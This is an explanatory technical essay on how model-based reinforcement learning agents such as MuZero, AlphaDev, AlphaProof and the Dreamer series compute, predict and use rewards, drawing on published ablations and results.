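It is surprising that MuZero plays so well if its imagined rewards are reliable only near familiar behaviour. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured what its search contributes in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used eight tasks, including Go on a small board, the block-pushing puzzle Sokoban and control of three simulated bodies, and switched the search on or off at different stages. On their scale, an untrained policy scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%.

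| Where the agent searched | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step of lookahead in training, no search when choosing moves | 46.7% |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Only to choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| During training and in the final test | 100% |

Search therefore helped mostly during training. At test time, it made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum. In most tasks, the policy network alone performed almost as well as the complete agent. By then, training had built the effects of past rewards into the policy's weights.

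Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the real simulator at test time, which turned MuZero into something like the program robot. The median improvement was only about 2 percentage points, although the score in Ms. Pac-Man more than doubled with the largest searches. The simulator gave the agent an unfair advantage in that game, because it reveals when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the screen does not show.

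Hamrick and colleagues then replaced the tree search with one that explores all actions equally. Performance collapsed, even when the simulator supplied exact dynamics and true rewards. The value function was the only learned part still in use, so its errors must have caused the collapse. They suggest that the values are least accurate after actions the policy rarely takes. An external reward rule therefore can't make a short search reliable if the values at the end of it are wrong.

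He et al. found a much larger gap between the learned model and the real simulator than Hamrick et al., who kept the value network. He et al. removed it, so their search depended entirely on predicted rewards. Together, the two studies suggest that MuZero tolerates weak reward predictions because it relies mostly on its value and policy networks.

### Chance events

The original MuZero has a deterministic dynamics function, which predicts one next state for each action. *λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) proved that MuZero's training method can learn the wrong values when events involve chance, even if the agent has a perfect stochastic model of its environment.

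Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. Training draws a next state from the model and adjusts its value towards a target from the state that followed in the real environment. Because the two draws are independent, the real state is equally likely to be good or bad whichever state the model draws, so the targets for both states average 0.5. The value function learns the correct average but not the difference between the two states, which a planner needs.

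Voelcker and colleagues tested this on a simulated human figure that has to run, adding random noise to its actions. They compared MuZero's loss with IterVAML, a related method that uses values to train the model but learns the value function separately. With strong noise, both performed worse, but the MuZero version dropped further, to the level of a baseline whose model was trained without using value.

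When Voelcker and colleagues made the models very small, MuZero's loss held up better than IterVAML. They think this is because MuZero's value targets include real rewards from the environment, while IterVAML's use predicted ones.

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning*, a 2025 paper by the same lead author, traces the bias to models that draw their next state at random. A deterministic model can avoid the bias even in a random environment by predicting a latent state with a value of 0.5. Value equivalence allows this even though no such state ever occurs. The original MuZero, whose model is deterministic, is therefore less exposed than the 2023 proof suggests. For random models, the paper recommends a corrected model loss and a separate, standard loss for the value function. In tests of MuZero-style training on simulated humanoids and dogs, the correction clearly improved results on the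 humanoids and helped less on the dogs.

### MuZero's answers to the five questions

The answers differ between Atari and the board games, mainly because the board-game version has no trained reward output.

| Question | Atari | Go, chess and shogi |
|---|---|---|
| Who computes the reward on real steps? | The video game | The rules of the game, at the end |
| What does planning use? | Predicted rewards and learned values | Learned values only |
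| Does the error in predicting reward change the world model? | Yes, along with the value and policy errors | There is no separate reward error, but the result changes the model through the value error |
| How much of the score comes from learned value? | Usually most of it | All of it |
| Can a designer replace the reward without retraining the rest? | No | No |

MuZero differs most from AlphaZero in what happens when the reward is changed. In AlphaZero, reversing the signs of wins and losses in the rules program at least changes the score of any checkmate the search finds. In MuZero, the same change would not affect any move until training had changed the network. In Atari, retraining only the reward output would leave the old value estimates in place, and these supply most of the score the search gives each action.

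Stored games could speed up the retraining. Schrittwieser and colleagues built a variant, MuZero Reanalyze, that runs new searches on old games to produce new training targets. If designers could recompute the reward for each stored step, the same method could begin to teach the agent the new task without new play. But the old games would mostly contain moves by an agent trying to win, so a model trained on them would be least accurate for the moves of an agent trying to lose.

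## How MuZero's relatives are rewarded in practical use

Most engineering problems don't come with a ready-made scoring rule as games do, so anyone who applies MuZero to one has to design the reward. DeepMind did this for video compression with MuZero, and for sorting routines and mathematical proofs with agents built on AlphaZero. In all three cases, an ordinary program measures or checks the agent's work, and a trained network predicts the outcome during the search.

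### Choosing how hard to compress each frame

Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, used MuZero to choose how coarsely libvpx compresses each frame of a video. Libvpx is an open-source codec, a program that compresses video for sending and reconstructs it for playback, and YouTube uses it. The setting for each frame is a whole number from 0 to 255, and lower numbers preserve more detail but use more bits. The user sets a limit on the bitrate, the average number of bits per second, and the *rate controller* chooses these numbers to give the best picture possible within that limit.

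The encoder measures quality as the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

where the error is the difference between the original pixels and the compressed ones. A higher PSNR means a closer match.

The choices for different frames depend on each other. Bits used on a still opening are not available for a fast scene later, and the codec encodes many frames by reference to others, so a sharper reference frame improves the frames that use it. A first pass through the video collects statistics on every frame, which give the agent rough information about the frames ahead.

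The standard way to turn a goal and a limit into one reward is to put a price on the limited resource:

reward = PSNR − λ × (bitrate − limit)

No single penalty weight λ suits every video. Suppose an extra 10 kilobits per second would raise PSNR by 0.05 in a clip of a person talking and by 0.5 in a clip of a football match. With λ = 0.01, the penalty for those kilobits is 0.1, so the agent goes over the limit on the football match. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 1, which keeps the agent within the limit. But the formula also rewards the agent for staying under the limit, so on the talking clip it now gives up 0.05 of PSNR to gain 1 in reward, and keeps cutting the bitrate long after it has met the limit.

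Mandhane and colleagues trained a version of MuZero with a reward of this kind and found it hard to tune. The version they stabilised needed about 3.6 times as many bits as libvpx's own rate controller for the same PSNR. It came within 5% of the limit in 0.68% of cases and exceeded it by more than 5% in about a quarter of cases.

### Self-competition

Their solution was to compare each attempt with the agent's own earlier attempts at the same clip and the same limit. For every such pair, a program keeps a moving average of the PSNR and of the overshoot, which is the bitrate minus the limit. After the agent has encoded a whole clip, the program returns 1 for a win or −1 for a loss:

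- If the new attempt or the average is over the limit, the attempt wins when its overshoot is no larger than the average overshoot.
- If both are within the limit, the attempt wins when its PSNR is at least as high as the average PSNR.

Suppose the averages for a clip are a PSNR of 36.0 and a bitrate 10 kilobits per second under the limit. An attempt with a PSNR of 36.4 and a bitrate 5 kilobits per second under the limit wins, but one with a PSNR of 37.0 and a bitrate 3 kilobits per second over the limit loses, despite the better picture. In the published pseudocode, the newest attempt makes up 90% of the updated average, so after the winning attempt the average PSNR is 0.1 × 36.0 + 0.9 × 36.4 = 36.36. An encoding under the limit with a PSNR of 36.3 would have won before that attempt but now loses.

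The measured size and quality of an encoding are external to the agent, and so is the rule for comparing encodings. The rule always ranks two encodings of the same clip in the same order, but the standard an encoding must meet rises as the agent improves.

The reward therefore can't show how good the agent is. An agent that had stopped improving would still win roughly half of its attempts through random variation, so Mandhane and colleagues had to judge progress against a fixed reference, libvpx's own controller. The network also doesn't receive the averages as input, so its value output has to predict whether an attempt will beat a standard that it isn't given. Some of the stored episodes it trains on were scored against an earlier, lower standard.

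The method must encode each clip several times at each limit before the averages are reliable, which takes a lot of computation for a large collection of videos. Mandhane and colleagues suggest that a network could learn to predict the averages for unfamiliar videos. The file size and PSNR would still be measured, but the pass mark would be a learned estimate.

### What the video agent planned with, and what it saved

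Like the board-game version of MuZero, the agent, MuZero-RC, has a dynamics function that outputs no reward and a value output trained on the win or loss at the end of the clip. It also predicts four measured quantities: the PSNR and number of bits of the last frame, and the expected PSNR and bitrate of the whole video. Mandhane and colleagues found these predictions crucial for learning how the encoder behaves. MuZero-RC searches with the learned value, although a planner could in principle apply the win-or-lose rule to the predicted PSNR and bitrate, together with the stored averages, much as the program robot would.

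The rate-control agent ran 200 simulations per frame in training. In the tests it ran none, because rate control has to be quick. Instead, it used the setting with the highest probability under its policy.

The tests used 3,062 five-second clips from a public set of YouTube videos. MuZero-RC needed 4.72% fewer bits than libvpx on average for the same PSNR. A variant whose score also rewarded a lower bitrate needed 6.28% fewer. MuZero-RC went over the limit in about 20% of cases, against 64% for libvpx. In one clip, libvpx had run out of bits by the time the scene changed near the end, while MuZero-RC had saved some.

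The savings were smaller on measures designed to reflect what viewers perceive. On one of them, VMAF, MuZero-RC saved only 0.53% and the variant 1.88%. PSNR is external and exact, but it only approximates how good a video looks, and some of the gain on PSNR did not carry over to these measures. Mandhane and colleagues note that a designer could replace PSNR with VMAF in the reward. That would require a small edit to the scoring program and a new training run, which took 15 hours in their setup.

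DeepMind then put the system into production on part of YouTube's live traffic. *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (DeepMind, 2022) reports an average bitrate reduction of 4% there.

### AlphaDev and the two value outputs

AlphaDev writes short programs in assembly language, the instructions that a processor carries out directly. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned this task into a single-player game in which each move adds one instruction. The agent's input is the program so far and the contents of the processor's memory and registers after the program runs on test inputs.

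Part of the reward is for correctness. After each move, a program runs the unfinished code on the test inputs and compares the results with the correct answers. For sorting three elements, the tests cover every possible order. Doing the same would take 4,683 tests for six elements and 47,293 for seven, but Mankowitz and colleagues proved that testing every sequence of zeros and ones is enough for this kind of program, which reduces the tests to 64 and 128. Another task, decoding integers in Google's data format, had only 80 test inputs, chosen to cover common cases, so a program could pass them all and still fail on a rare input.

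The rest of the reward is for speed, which the designers scored in two ways. For routines that always sort the same number of elements, they penalised each added instruction, because length and running time were almost perfectly correlated (0.98 or higher). For routines that accept sequences of different lengths, they timed the programs on real machines, because longer programs were not reliably slower. The correlation was −0.02 for up to four elements and −0.68 for up to five, where longer programs tended to be faster. Each timing score was the fifth percentile of 1,000 measurements, since interference from other processes can only make a program look slower.

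Timing programs is too slow to repeat throughout a search, so AlphaDev's network has two value outputs. One predicts the correctness reward still to come. The other predicts the running time and is trained on measured times. During a search, AlphaDev uses the predicted time instead of measuring it, and Mankowitz and colleagues report that it had to time fewer than one in 50,000 of the programs it generated. Using two outputs worked substantially better than using a single combined value. In principle, a designer could also change the weight on speed without retraining either output, although both estimates assume that the old policy will finish the program.

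The main version of AlphaDev extends AlphaZero, so its search uses the real effects of each instruction. For sorting six, seven and eight elements, the designers switched to MuZero's learned model to make the agent faster. This version also had a different network and some correct programs to learn from, and it used three, two and one fewer instructions, respectively, than the best human routines. The same task can therefore suit either kind of planner.

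### From the reward to the C++ library

AlphaDev's sorting routine for three elements has 17 instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark, and its routine for five has 42 instead of 46. Engineers translated the routines into C++ and added them to LLVM's standard library, which millions of developers use. Sorting five elements became up to 70% faster, partly due to removing branches, the points where a program chooses between two paths. Sorting more than 250,000 elements became about 1.7% faster, though on one Intel processor, sorting 262,144 decimal numbers became about 1.2% slower.

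For five elements, the engineers chose a program with 43 instructions over the one that scored best because it led to faster C++. The length penalty was external, but it measured assembly code, and the library needed C++ that would compile to fast code.

*Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) found a similar gap for three elements. In single online runs, after subtracting the benchmark's overhead, AlphaDev's routine took about 6% longer than a plain C++ version with one compiler and 24% longer with another. Newer versions of those compilers turn the plain version into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. Two runs are weak evidence about speed in general, but they suggest that the near-perfect correlation the designers measured between length and time in programs from their own search may not hold for every program.

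### AlphaProof and the proof checker

Mathematical proof has an unusually strict external check. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which works in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Each move AlphaProof makes is a tactic, a short command that transforms what remains to be proved. Lean carries out each tactic during the search and rejects invalid ones, so AlphaProof needs no learned model of what a tactic does.

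The agent receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits the problem into two parts that need 3 and 5 further tactics, the return from that point is −5 instead of −8, because only the longer branch counts. This encourages the agent to split problems into parts of similar difficulty. A value output estimates the number of tactics left, and the search prioritises states that seem closer to a proof.

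This reward gives −1 for every valid tactic, whether or not the tactic leads towards a proof. Training, however, uses only the attempts that end with Lean accepting a complete proof or disproof. The value output therefore learns to predict the length of successful proofs and never trains on dead ends. A bad estimate can waste days of computing, but it can't make a false proof count as a success.

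The search environment contains shortcuts that ordinary Lean lacks. To work on one part of a problem at a time, it temporarily marks the other parts as solved, using an axiom that closes them without proof. Hubert and colleagues therefore run every finished proof through standard Lean and check that it relies only on Lean's three commonly accepted axioms.

AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, with two to three days of problem-specific training for each. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned a silver-medal score.

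Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone has to ensure that the statement matches the intended problem. Experts translated the 2024 problems into Lean by hand. The project's automatic translator got 60% of 50 earlier olympiad problems right at the first attempt. Such errors mattered little in training, since Lean can still check a mistranslated problem, but they mattered more in testing. Hubert and colleagues had to correct a standard benchmark in which some statements were false and others had contradictory assumptions. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean would accept a proof of those statements, much as the corridor robot's program returns 1 for docking with a worn-out battery.

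### The five questions for video and sorting

| Question | MuZero-RC | AlphaDev, main version |
|---|---|---|
| Who computes the reward on real steps? | The encoder measures size and PSNR, and a fixed rule compares them with the agent's past averages | A program tests the output and counts instructions or times the code |
| What does planning use? | Learned values only | Real instructions and correctness tests, plus learned values for correctness and running time |
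| Does the error in predicting reward change the world model? | There is no separate reward error, but the value error and the errors in predicting size and PSNR do | There is no learned dynamics model, but value errors change the network's representation of programs |
| How much of the score comes from learned value? | All of it in training; the tests used no search | All of the estimate of running time, and part of the estimate of correctness |
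| Can a designer replace the reward without retraining the rest? | No | Only the program that executes instructions carries over; the values and policy need retraining |

During training, all three systems measure reward outside the agent wherever a program can do so, but their search still relies on learned estimates of it. The systems differ in whether mistakes caused by those estimates can be caught before the output is used. Engineers can test a sorting routine before they release it, and Lean checks a proof before anyone accepts it. The rate controller chooses each frame's setting only once, so its mistakes end up in the video.

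### How much of this is in everyday use

Few organisations have published evidence of an agent that plans with a learned model in a working product. YouTube's rate controller is the best-documented case, and the version in the published tests planned only during training. In AlphaDev's case, the product contains code that the agent found but does not run the agent itself. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reports that MuZero's video work had expanded to grouping frames and choosing which ones to use as references. It also reports that using AlphaZero to assign computing jobs in Google's data centres cut underused hardware by up to 19%, but only in experimental trials.

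A more recent deployment uses a learned world model but no reward. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy inside a video-generating model and used it in comma.ai's driver-assistance system. They believe it was the first deployed policy to learn from its own actions inside a learned world model. On the road, the policy outputs steering and acceleration directly, without searching.

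The policy learns to match the path that a human driver would take, rather than to maximize a reward. A trained network predicts that path using images and positions from a few seconds later in the same recorded drive, among other inputs. Its predictions therefore steer a car that has drifted off course back to where the human driver ended up. Goff and colleagues often train this network jointly with the world model so that the two share representations. The recordings of human driving are external, but in simulation the standard for good driving is a learned prediction, which can come from the same network that predicts the road.

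## Dreamer 1 to 3, with a reward predictor inside the world model

MuZero uses its learned model to search before it moves. The Dreamer agents use theirs to train the policy, called the actor, on imagined trajectories, with a reward predictor inside the world model predicting the reward at every step. The actor then acts in the real environment without looking ahead.

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first Dreamer, which controls simulated robots from camera images alone. Its predecessor, PlaNet, had the same world model but planned each action instead of training an actor. On 20 tasks scored out of 1,000, Dreamer averaged 823 after 5 million steps and PlaNet averaged 333. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) adapted the design to Atari as DreamerV2, the first agent to reach human-level scores there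 by learning its behaviour entirely inside a learned model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which handles more than 150 tasks with the same settings. *Nature* later published it as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*.

### The recurrent state-space model

Dreamer's world model is a *recurrent state-space model*. A single camera image rarely shows everything that matters. For example, a picture of the corridor robot doesn't show how fast it is rolling. The latent state therefore has two parts: a memory h, which carries information forward from earlier steps, and a code z for the current image. In DreamerV3, six networks compute or use them:

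- The *sequence model* computes the memory h_t from the previous memory, code and action.
- The *encoder* computes the code z_t from the memory and the current image.
- The *dynamics predictor* guesses z_t from the memory alone, without the image.
- The *reward predictor* estimates the reward from h_t and z_t.
- The *continuation predictor* estimates the probability that the run goes on, also from h_t and z_t.
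- The *decoder* redraws the image from h_t and z_t.

Imagined steps have no images, so the dynamics predictor's prediction replaces the encoder's code. In DreamerV2, the code consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, and the model draws these values at random from the probabilities it predicts. It can therefore imagine different futures from the same state, unlike the original MuZero.

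The continuation predictor learns the rule for when a run ends, so another part of the task is inside the network. MBPO's users have to write this rule by hand.

All six networks train together on recorded experience. For each step, DreamerV3 adds up five errors:

loss = image error + reward error + continuation error + dynamics error + 0.1 × representation error

The dynamics and representation errors both measure the gap between the encoder's code and the dynamics predictor's guess. Because of stop-gradients, the dynamics error only moves the guess towards the code, and the representation error only moves the code towards the guess, a tenth as strongly. The reward predictor has no stop-gradient between it and the latent state, so by default the reward error changes the same weights that represent the world. This is also true in MuZero, but in Dreamer the reward error competes with an image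 error.

### One update, from real reward to predicted reward

A DreamerV3 training cycle has five stages:

1. **Acting.** The actor picks an action, the environment returns an image and a real reward, and the agent stores both.
2. **Updating the world model.** The agent draws 16 stored sequences of 64 steps. The reward predictor's error is its distance from the stored rewards, so real reward changes the network's weights here.
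3. **Imagining.** Starting from the latent states of stored steps, the actor and the dynamics predictor generate new sequences of about 15 steps. Every reward in them is a prediction.
4. **Updating the critic.** The critic trains on returns computed from the predicted rewards. In DreamerV3, it also trains on stored sequences with real rewards, at 0.3 times the weight.
5. **Updating the actor.** The actor trains only on imagined returns.

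The return mixes predicted rewards with the critic's own estimates. In the form that DreamerV2 uses, it is

R_t = r_t + γc_t × [(1 − λ)v_(t+1) + λR_(t+1)]

where r_t is the predicted reward for the step, c_t is the predicted probability of continuing, v is the critic's value, and λ is 0.95. At the last imagined state, R is simply v.

Suppose the corridor robot trains this way, still with γ = 0.9, and its reward predictor gives 0.6 for the step onto the charger instead of 1. The robot correctly predicts that every other step gives 0 and that the run ends at the charger. The imagined return from cell 4 is 0.6. If the critic values cell 4 at 0.5, the return from cell 3 is 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.54. The true values are 1 and 0.9, so the critic trains towards targets that are far too low, and the actor's training favours heading for the charger less than it should.

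A stored sequence in which the robot really docked gives cell 4 a target of 1. If this target and the imagined one occurred equally often, the critic would settle at (0.6 + 0.3 × 1)/1.3 = 0.69. The real reward corrects only part of the error, because the imagined returns carry more weight. Stage 2 has to correct the rest by training the reward predictor towards 1.

Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV2 trained its actor on 468 billion imagined states in a run where it received only about 50 million real images.

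DreamerV2 sets the horizon at 15 steps. The DreamerV3 paper gives 16 in its text and 15 in its list of settings, possibly because 15 steps connect 16 states. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a DreamerV3 implementation in which a setting of 15 produces 15 states, and 14 transitions for training on returns.

As in MuZero, most of each return comes from learned values. In a task that gives the same reward at every step, predicted rewards make up about 3% of the return from the first imagined state at DreamerV3's settings (γ = 0.997) and about 10% with the first Dreamer's γ of 0.99. A small error in predicted reward can still change which of two actions DreamerV3's actor favors, because the actor learns from the difference between the return and the critic's estimate for the same state.

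The first Dreamer's experiments show that the critic matters. Hafner and colleagues trained a version without it, whose actor maximized only the imagined rewards within the horizon. This version succeeded only at tasks that call for quick reactions, such as walking. With a horizon of 20, the full agent beat both this version and PlaNet on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other 4.

The versions also differ in how the actor uses the reward predictor. The first Dreamer passes gradients back through the critic, the reward predictor and the dynamics to calculate how a small change in each action would change the predicted return. This requires a differentiable reward function, such as a learned predictor. A game's scoring program usually isn't differentiable. DreamerV3 instead makes sampled actions more likely when their return exceeds the critic's estimate. This would also work with rewards from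 an ordinary program.

### Stopping the reward gradient

Hafner and colleagues tested whether Dreamer needs reward to shape its latent state, using DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games. They added a stop-gradient so that the reward predictor still trained but its error no longer reached the latent state. In a separate test, they did the same to the image error. They counted a game as tied if the scores with and without the stop-gradient were within 5% of each other.

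| Gradient stopped | Games improved | Games worsened | Games tied | Median score (human gamer = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 1.64 |
| Reward | 15 | 22 | 18 | 1.68 |
| Image | 3 | 51 | 1 | 0.04 |

"Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models" concludes that DreamerV2 learns general representations from images alone. It also suggests that a latent state not specialized for previously experienced rewards may generalize better to new situations, which would explain the 15 improvements.

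The evidence for the first conclusion is fairly strong. If stopping the reward gradient made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 15 would occur by chance about a third of the time. The mean score did fall, from 11.33 to 6.18, but Hafner and colleagues warn that this measure depends heavily on a few games that the human gamer played badly. The suggestion about generalization has weaker support, because chance could also produce the 15 improvements.

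The effect may also have been small because the reward gradient that the stop-gradient removed was already weak. This would be the case if DreamerV2 had the same imbalance between image error and reward error as the Dreamer agent in *HarmonyDream*. The test would then show that DreamerV2 can do without a weak reward gradient, but a stronger one might still have helped. It might have helped in Video Pinball, where DreamerV2 did poorly. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the image error does little to train the model to represent the ball, which takes up a single pixel.

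Even with the stop-gradient, the continuation predictor could still shape the latent state. It is trained to predict when a game is over, which often depends on how well the agent is playing. Reward also still determined how the actor behaved, and so which images the world model trained on.

Hafner and colleagues repeated the comparison with DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks, this time stopping the reward and value gradients together. Their learning curves show that performance depends mostly on reconstructing the input, and that the reward and value gradients improve it further on some tasks. The reference to value gradients implies that value errors can shape DreamerV3's latent state, presumably through the critic's training on stored sequences. In DreamerV2, the critic's gradients never reach the world model.

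In both versions, a designer could separate the world model's weights from reward with a modest drawback. This would change the answer to only one of the five questions, and the actor would still train on predicted rewards.

### Dreamers without a decoder

When Hafner and colleagues removed the image error and trained the first Dreamer's latent state only by predicting rewards, the agent failed to learn most tasks, though they thought more experience might help. Errors related to reward can be enough for MuZero, but it also learns from values and policies, and it uses far more computation. The DreamerV2 paper estimates 80 accelerator-days to train MuZero on one Atari game, compared with 10 for DreamerV2.

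*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) brought MuZero's approach to DreamerV3. It kept a decoder only to show what the model represented, and the decoder's gradients did not train the rest of the model. The latent state learns from predicting reward, continuation, value and the action the agent took between two images. Predicting the action makes the model represent what the agent can control, even when rewards are rare.

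MuDreamer averaged 784.7 on 20 visual control tasks, compared with 739.6 for DreamerV3. The DreamerV3 figure comes from an early version of its paper. The revised version gives 861 on the same benchmark, so MuDreamer's lead no longer holds.

MuDreamer's advantage over DreamerV3 is much larger with distracting backgrounds. Burchi and Timofte replaced the plain background of each task with videos of driving cars. MuDreamer averaged 517.0 and DreamerV3 averaged 83.6. When they decoded the latent states, DreamerV3's images showed details of the video but were often missing the robot's body, while MuDreamer's showed the body against a blurred or plain background. In a task that involves catching a ball in a cup, MuDreamer scored 904.5 and DreamerV3 scored 27.9.

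An image error counts every pixel, whether or not it is relevant to the task. The other prediction tasks favor a model that leaves out the cars. Letting reward shape the world model has this benefit, which a designer may lose by adding a stop-gradient, but it may also lead the model to leave out things that a later task needs.

Burchi and Timofte also tested MuDreamer with parts removed, using plain backgrounds. The average score fell from 784.7 to 628.8 without the value predictor and to 648.0 without the action predictor. With both removed, only reward, continuation and the agreement between code and guess trained the latent state, and the average was 505.4. Reward prediction therefore supports a usable model on some control tasks, where reward often changes from step to step with the body's position.

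It works much less well in Crafter, where rewards are sparse. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, replaced DreamerV3's decoder with a network that predicts a summary of the next image instead of its pixels. The summary is itself a learned vector, and a stop-gradient keeps this error from pulling the summary towards the prediction. They measured performance with the Crafter score, which gives more credit for unlocking new achievements than for repeating familiar ones:

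| Agent | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 14.5% |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% |
| Dreamer-CDP with reward gradients stopped | 12.7% |
| Dreamer-CDP without the summary prediction | 3.2% |
| MuDreamer | 7.3% |

The difference in score between DreamerV3 and Dreamer-CDP is within the variation between runs, but DreamerV3 earned more total reward, 11.7 per run to Dreamer-CDP's 9.8. Stopping the reward gradients lowered Dreamer-CDP's score by about a fifth, a larger effect than in most of DreamerV2's games. Most of the useful signal still came from predicting the next observation. Hauri and Zenke attribute MuDreamer's low score to Crafter's actions, which give comparatively little information about what changes on the screen.

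These agents train the latent state with a different objective, but they keep the reward predictor and use it in imagination. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) does the same. It trains the latent state to match a summary of the current image while avoiding duplicate information, and leaves the rest of DreamerV3's world model, actor and critic unchanged.

### Changes to the reward itself

Dreamer's designers also adjusted the rewards, both in the environment and inside the agent. Some adjustments change what the agent pursues, and others only make learning more stable.

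In Minecraft, the original reward comes from outside the agent and depends heavily on the people who write it. DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds in the game from scratch, without human examples. Hafner and colleagues gave it 1 point the first time it reached each of 12 milestones in a run, from the first log to the diamond, with no extra reward for later milestones. They also subtracted 0.01 for each heart of health lost and added 0.01 for each heart regained, without testing whether this helped.

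They also corrected a mistake in the environment they started from. It ended a run as soon as the player broke diamond ore, often before the player picked up the diamond and earned the reward. Even a perfectly accurate reward predictor could not have fixed that. All ten agents found at least one diamond during training, but by the end only 0.4% of runs produced one.

Each milestone is rewarded only once, so collecting a log can earn 1 point or nothing. Hafner and colleagues therefore include in the agent's input the largest number of each item it has held during the run. These numbers show which milestones the agent has reached, so its reward predictor doesn't need to store that information.

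In earlier versions, Hafner and colleagues passed Atari rewards through tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. This is the clearest change to the goal inside the agent. The game still computes the reward, but the agent trains to maximize the squeezed value. A reward of 1 becomes 0.76, and a reward of 10 becomes almost exactly 1. Two 1-point items are then worth 1.52, more than a single 10-point item, so an agent that has to choose between them would learn to take the two small items and score 8 fewer points in the game.

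DreamerV3 avoids this by using an encoding that it can reverse. The *symlog* function compresses large numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

DreamerV3 trains its reward and value predictions on *two-hot* targets, which, like MuZero's, split each number between the two nearest bins. The bins are close together near zero and further apart for larger numbers. The average of the bins, weighted by the target, equals the original number, so the encoding doesn't change the reward. It stabilizes learning because the size of the gradient depends on the predicted probabilities, not on the size of the reward.

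The order of these operations matters when rewards are random. Suppose an action earns 0 or 100 with equal probability, so its average reward is 50. A network that learned the average of the compressed rewards and then reversed the compression would predict about 9. DreamerV3 averages the bins at their uncompressed values, so it predicts 50. MuZero averages its compressed bins first and then reverses the compression, which would give about 30. An encoding can therefore make an agent avoid gambles even if it preserves every reward exactly.

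*Return normalization* adjusts the balance between reward and exploration. DreamerV3's actor gets a small bonus for keeping its actions random. To let one bonus size work for every task, the agent divides its returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles. If the gap is 50 and a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the gap becomes 500 and the actor learns as before. Normalization doesn't change which of two actions has the higher return, but it changes how much return the actor will give up for randomness. The agent doesn't divide by the gap when it is less than 1, so the bonus can outweigh the returns if they are all tiny.

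With *zero initialization*, Hafner and colleagues start the output-layer weights of the reward predictor and critic at zero. Random initial weights can produce predictions of large rewards that don't exist, which the actor then pursues early in training. With zero weights, all bins start with equal probability, and since the positive and negative bins mirror each other, the average prediction is 0. Training on real rewards soon moves the weights away from zero, so this affects only the beginning.

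The critic's extra training on stored rewards doesn't change the intended task either. Hafner and colleagues added it for environments where rewards are hard to predict. It stabilizes learning and also lets real rewards reach the critic without passing through the reward predictor. The training targets still depend partly on imagination, because they use imagined returns to estimate what follows each stored step.

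Some settings that designers choose for stability also change the goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, DreamerV2 did better with a discount factor of 0.99 than with its usual higher one, possibly because the critic's estimates were more stable. But a lower discount factor makes distant rewards count for less. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the reward predictor may also have helped in this game by generalizing, which would spread a rare reward over similar states. A later method, DreamSmooth, spreads rewards out deliberately.

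### Supplying the task after the world model

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a Dreamer world model can learn without a task and have a reward added later. Its agent, Plan2Explore, explores in simulated robot bodies using only camera images.

During exploration, the agent's reward is novelty. Five small networks each predict a summary of the next image from the current latent state and action, and the novelty of a step is the variance of their predictions:

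novelty = sum of (prediction − average prediction)² / (5 − 1)

If the five networks predict 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for one feature, the novelty is 10/4 = 2.5. If they all predict 3, it is 0. As in PETS's ensemble, the networks disagree most where data are scarce, so the reward for revisiting a place fades. Rewarding disagreement also keeps the agent from watching random noise forever, because with enough data all five networks predict the same average.

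The agent predicts where its networks' outputs will differ and trains an actor to go there. Its reward is therefore internal throughout this phase and changes as the networks learn.

Sekar and colleagues then supply a task as an ordinary reward function. For running backwards, it is

reward = backward speed / 10, limited to the range from 0 to 1

with speed in metres per second. The agent can't apply this formula to its latent states. Instead, the reward function labels the stored experience, and a new reward predictor learns to reproduce the labels from latent states. A new actor and critic then train on the predicted rewards in imagination. The designer writes the rule, but the agent practises with a learned copy of it.

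Plan2Explore averaged 564 over 20 tasks with no further experience of the environment. This was 81% of the 695 averaged by an ordinary Dreamer that had access to the task reward throughout. Replacing novelty-seeking with random exploration lowered the average to 342. In a second test on eight tasks, the agents explored for 1 million steps and then collected 150,000 steps aimed at the task. Plan2Explore averaged 644, which was 92% of Dreamer's 700.

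The averages hide large differences between tasks. Plan2Explore scored 433 to Dreamer's 337 at making a one-legged figure hop, but only 183 to Dreamer's 921 at making a four-legged figure walk. A world model learned without reward can be good enough for many tasks in the same environment but lack what another needs.

In the reverse experiment, the model learns with one task and the designer then changes it. Sekar and colleagues trained Dreamer to make the half-cheetah run forwards, then used its model and data for running backwards and for flipping in either direction. Dreamer did about as badly on the new tasks as an agent that had explored at random, while Plan2Explore did well on all of them. The researchers conclude that the task-trained Dreamer had not learned a global model of its world.

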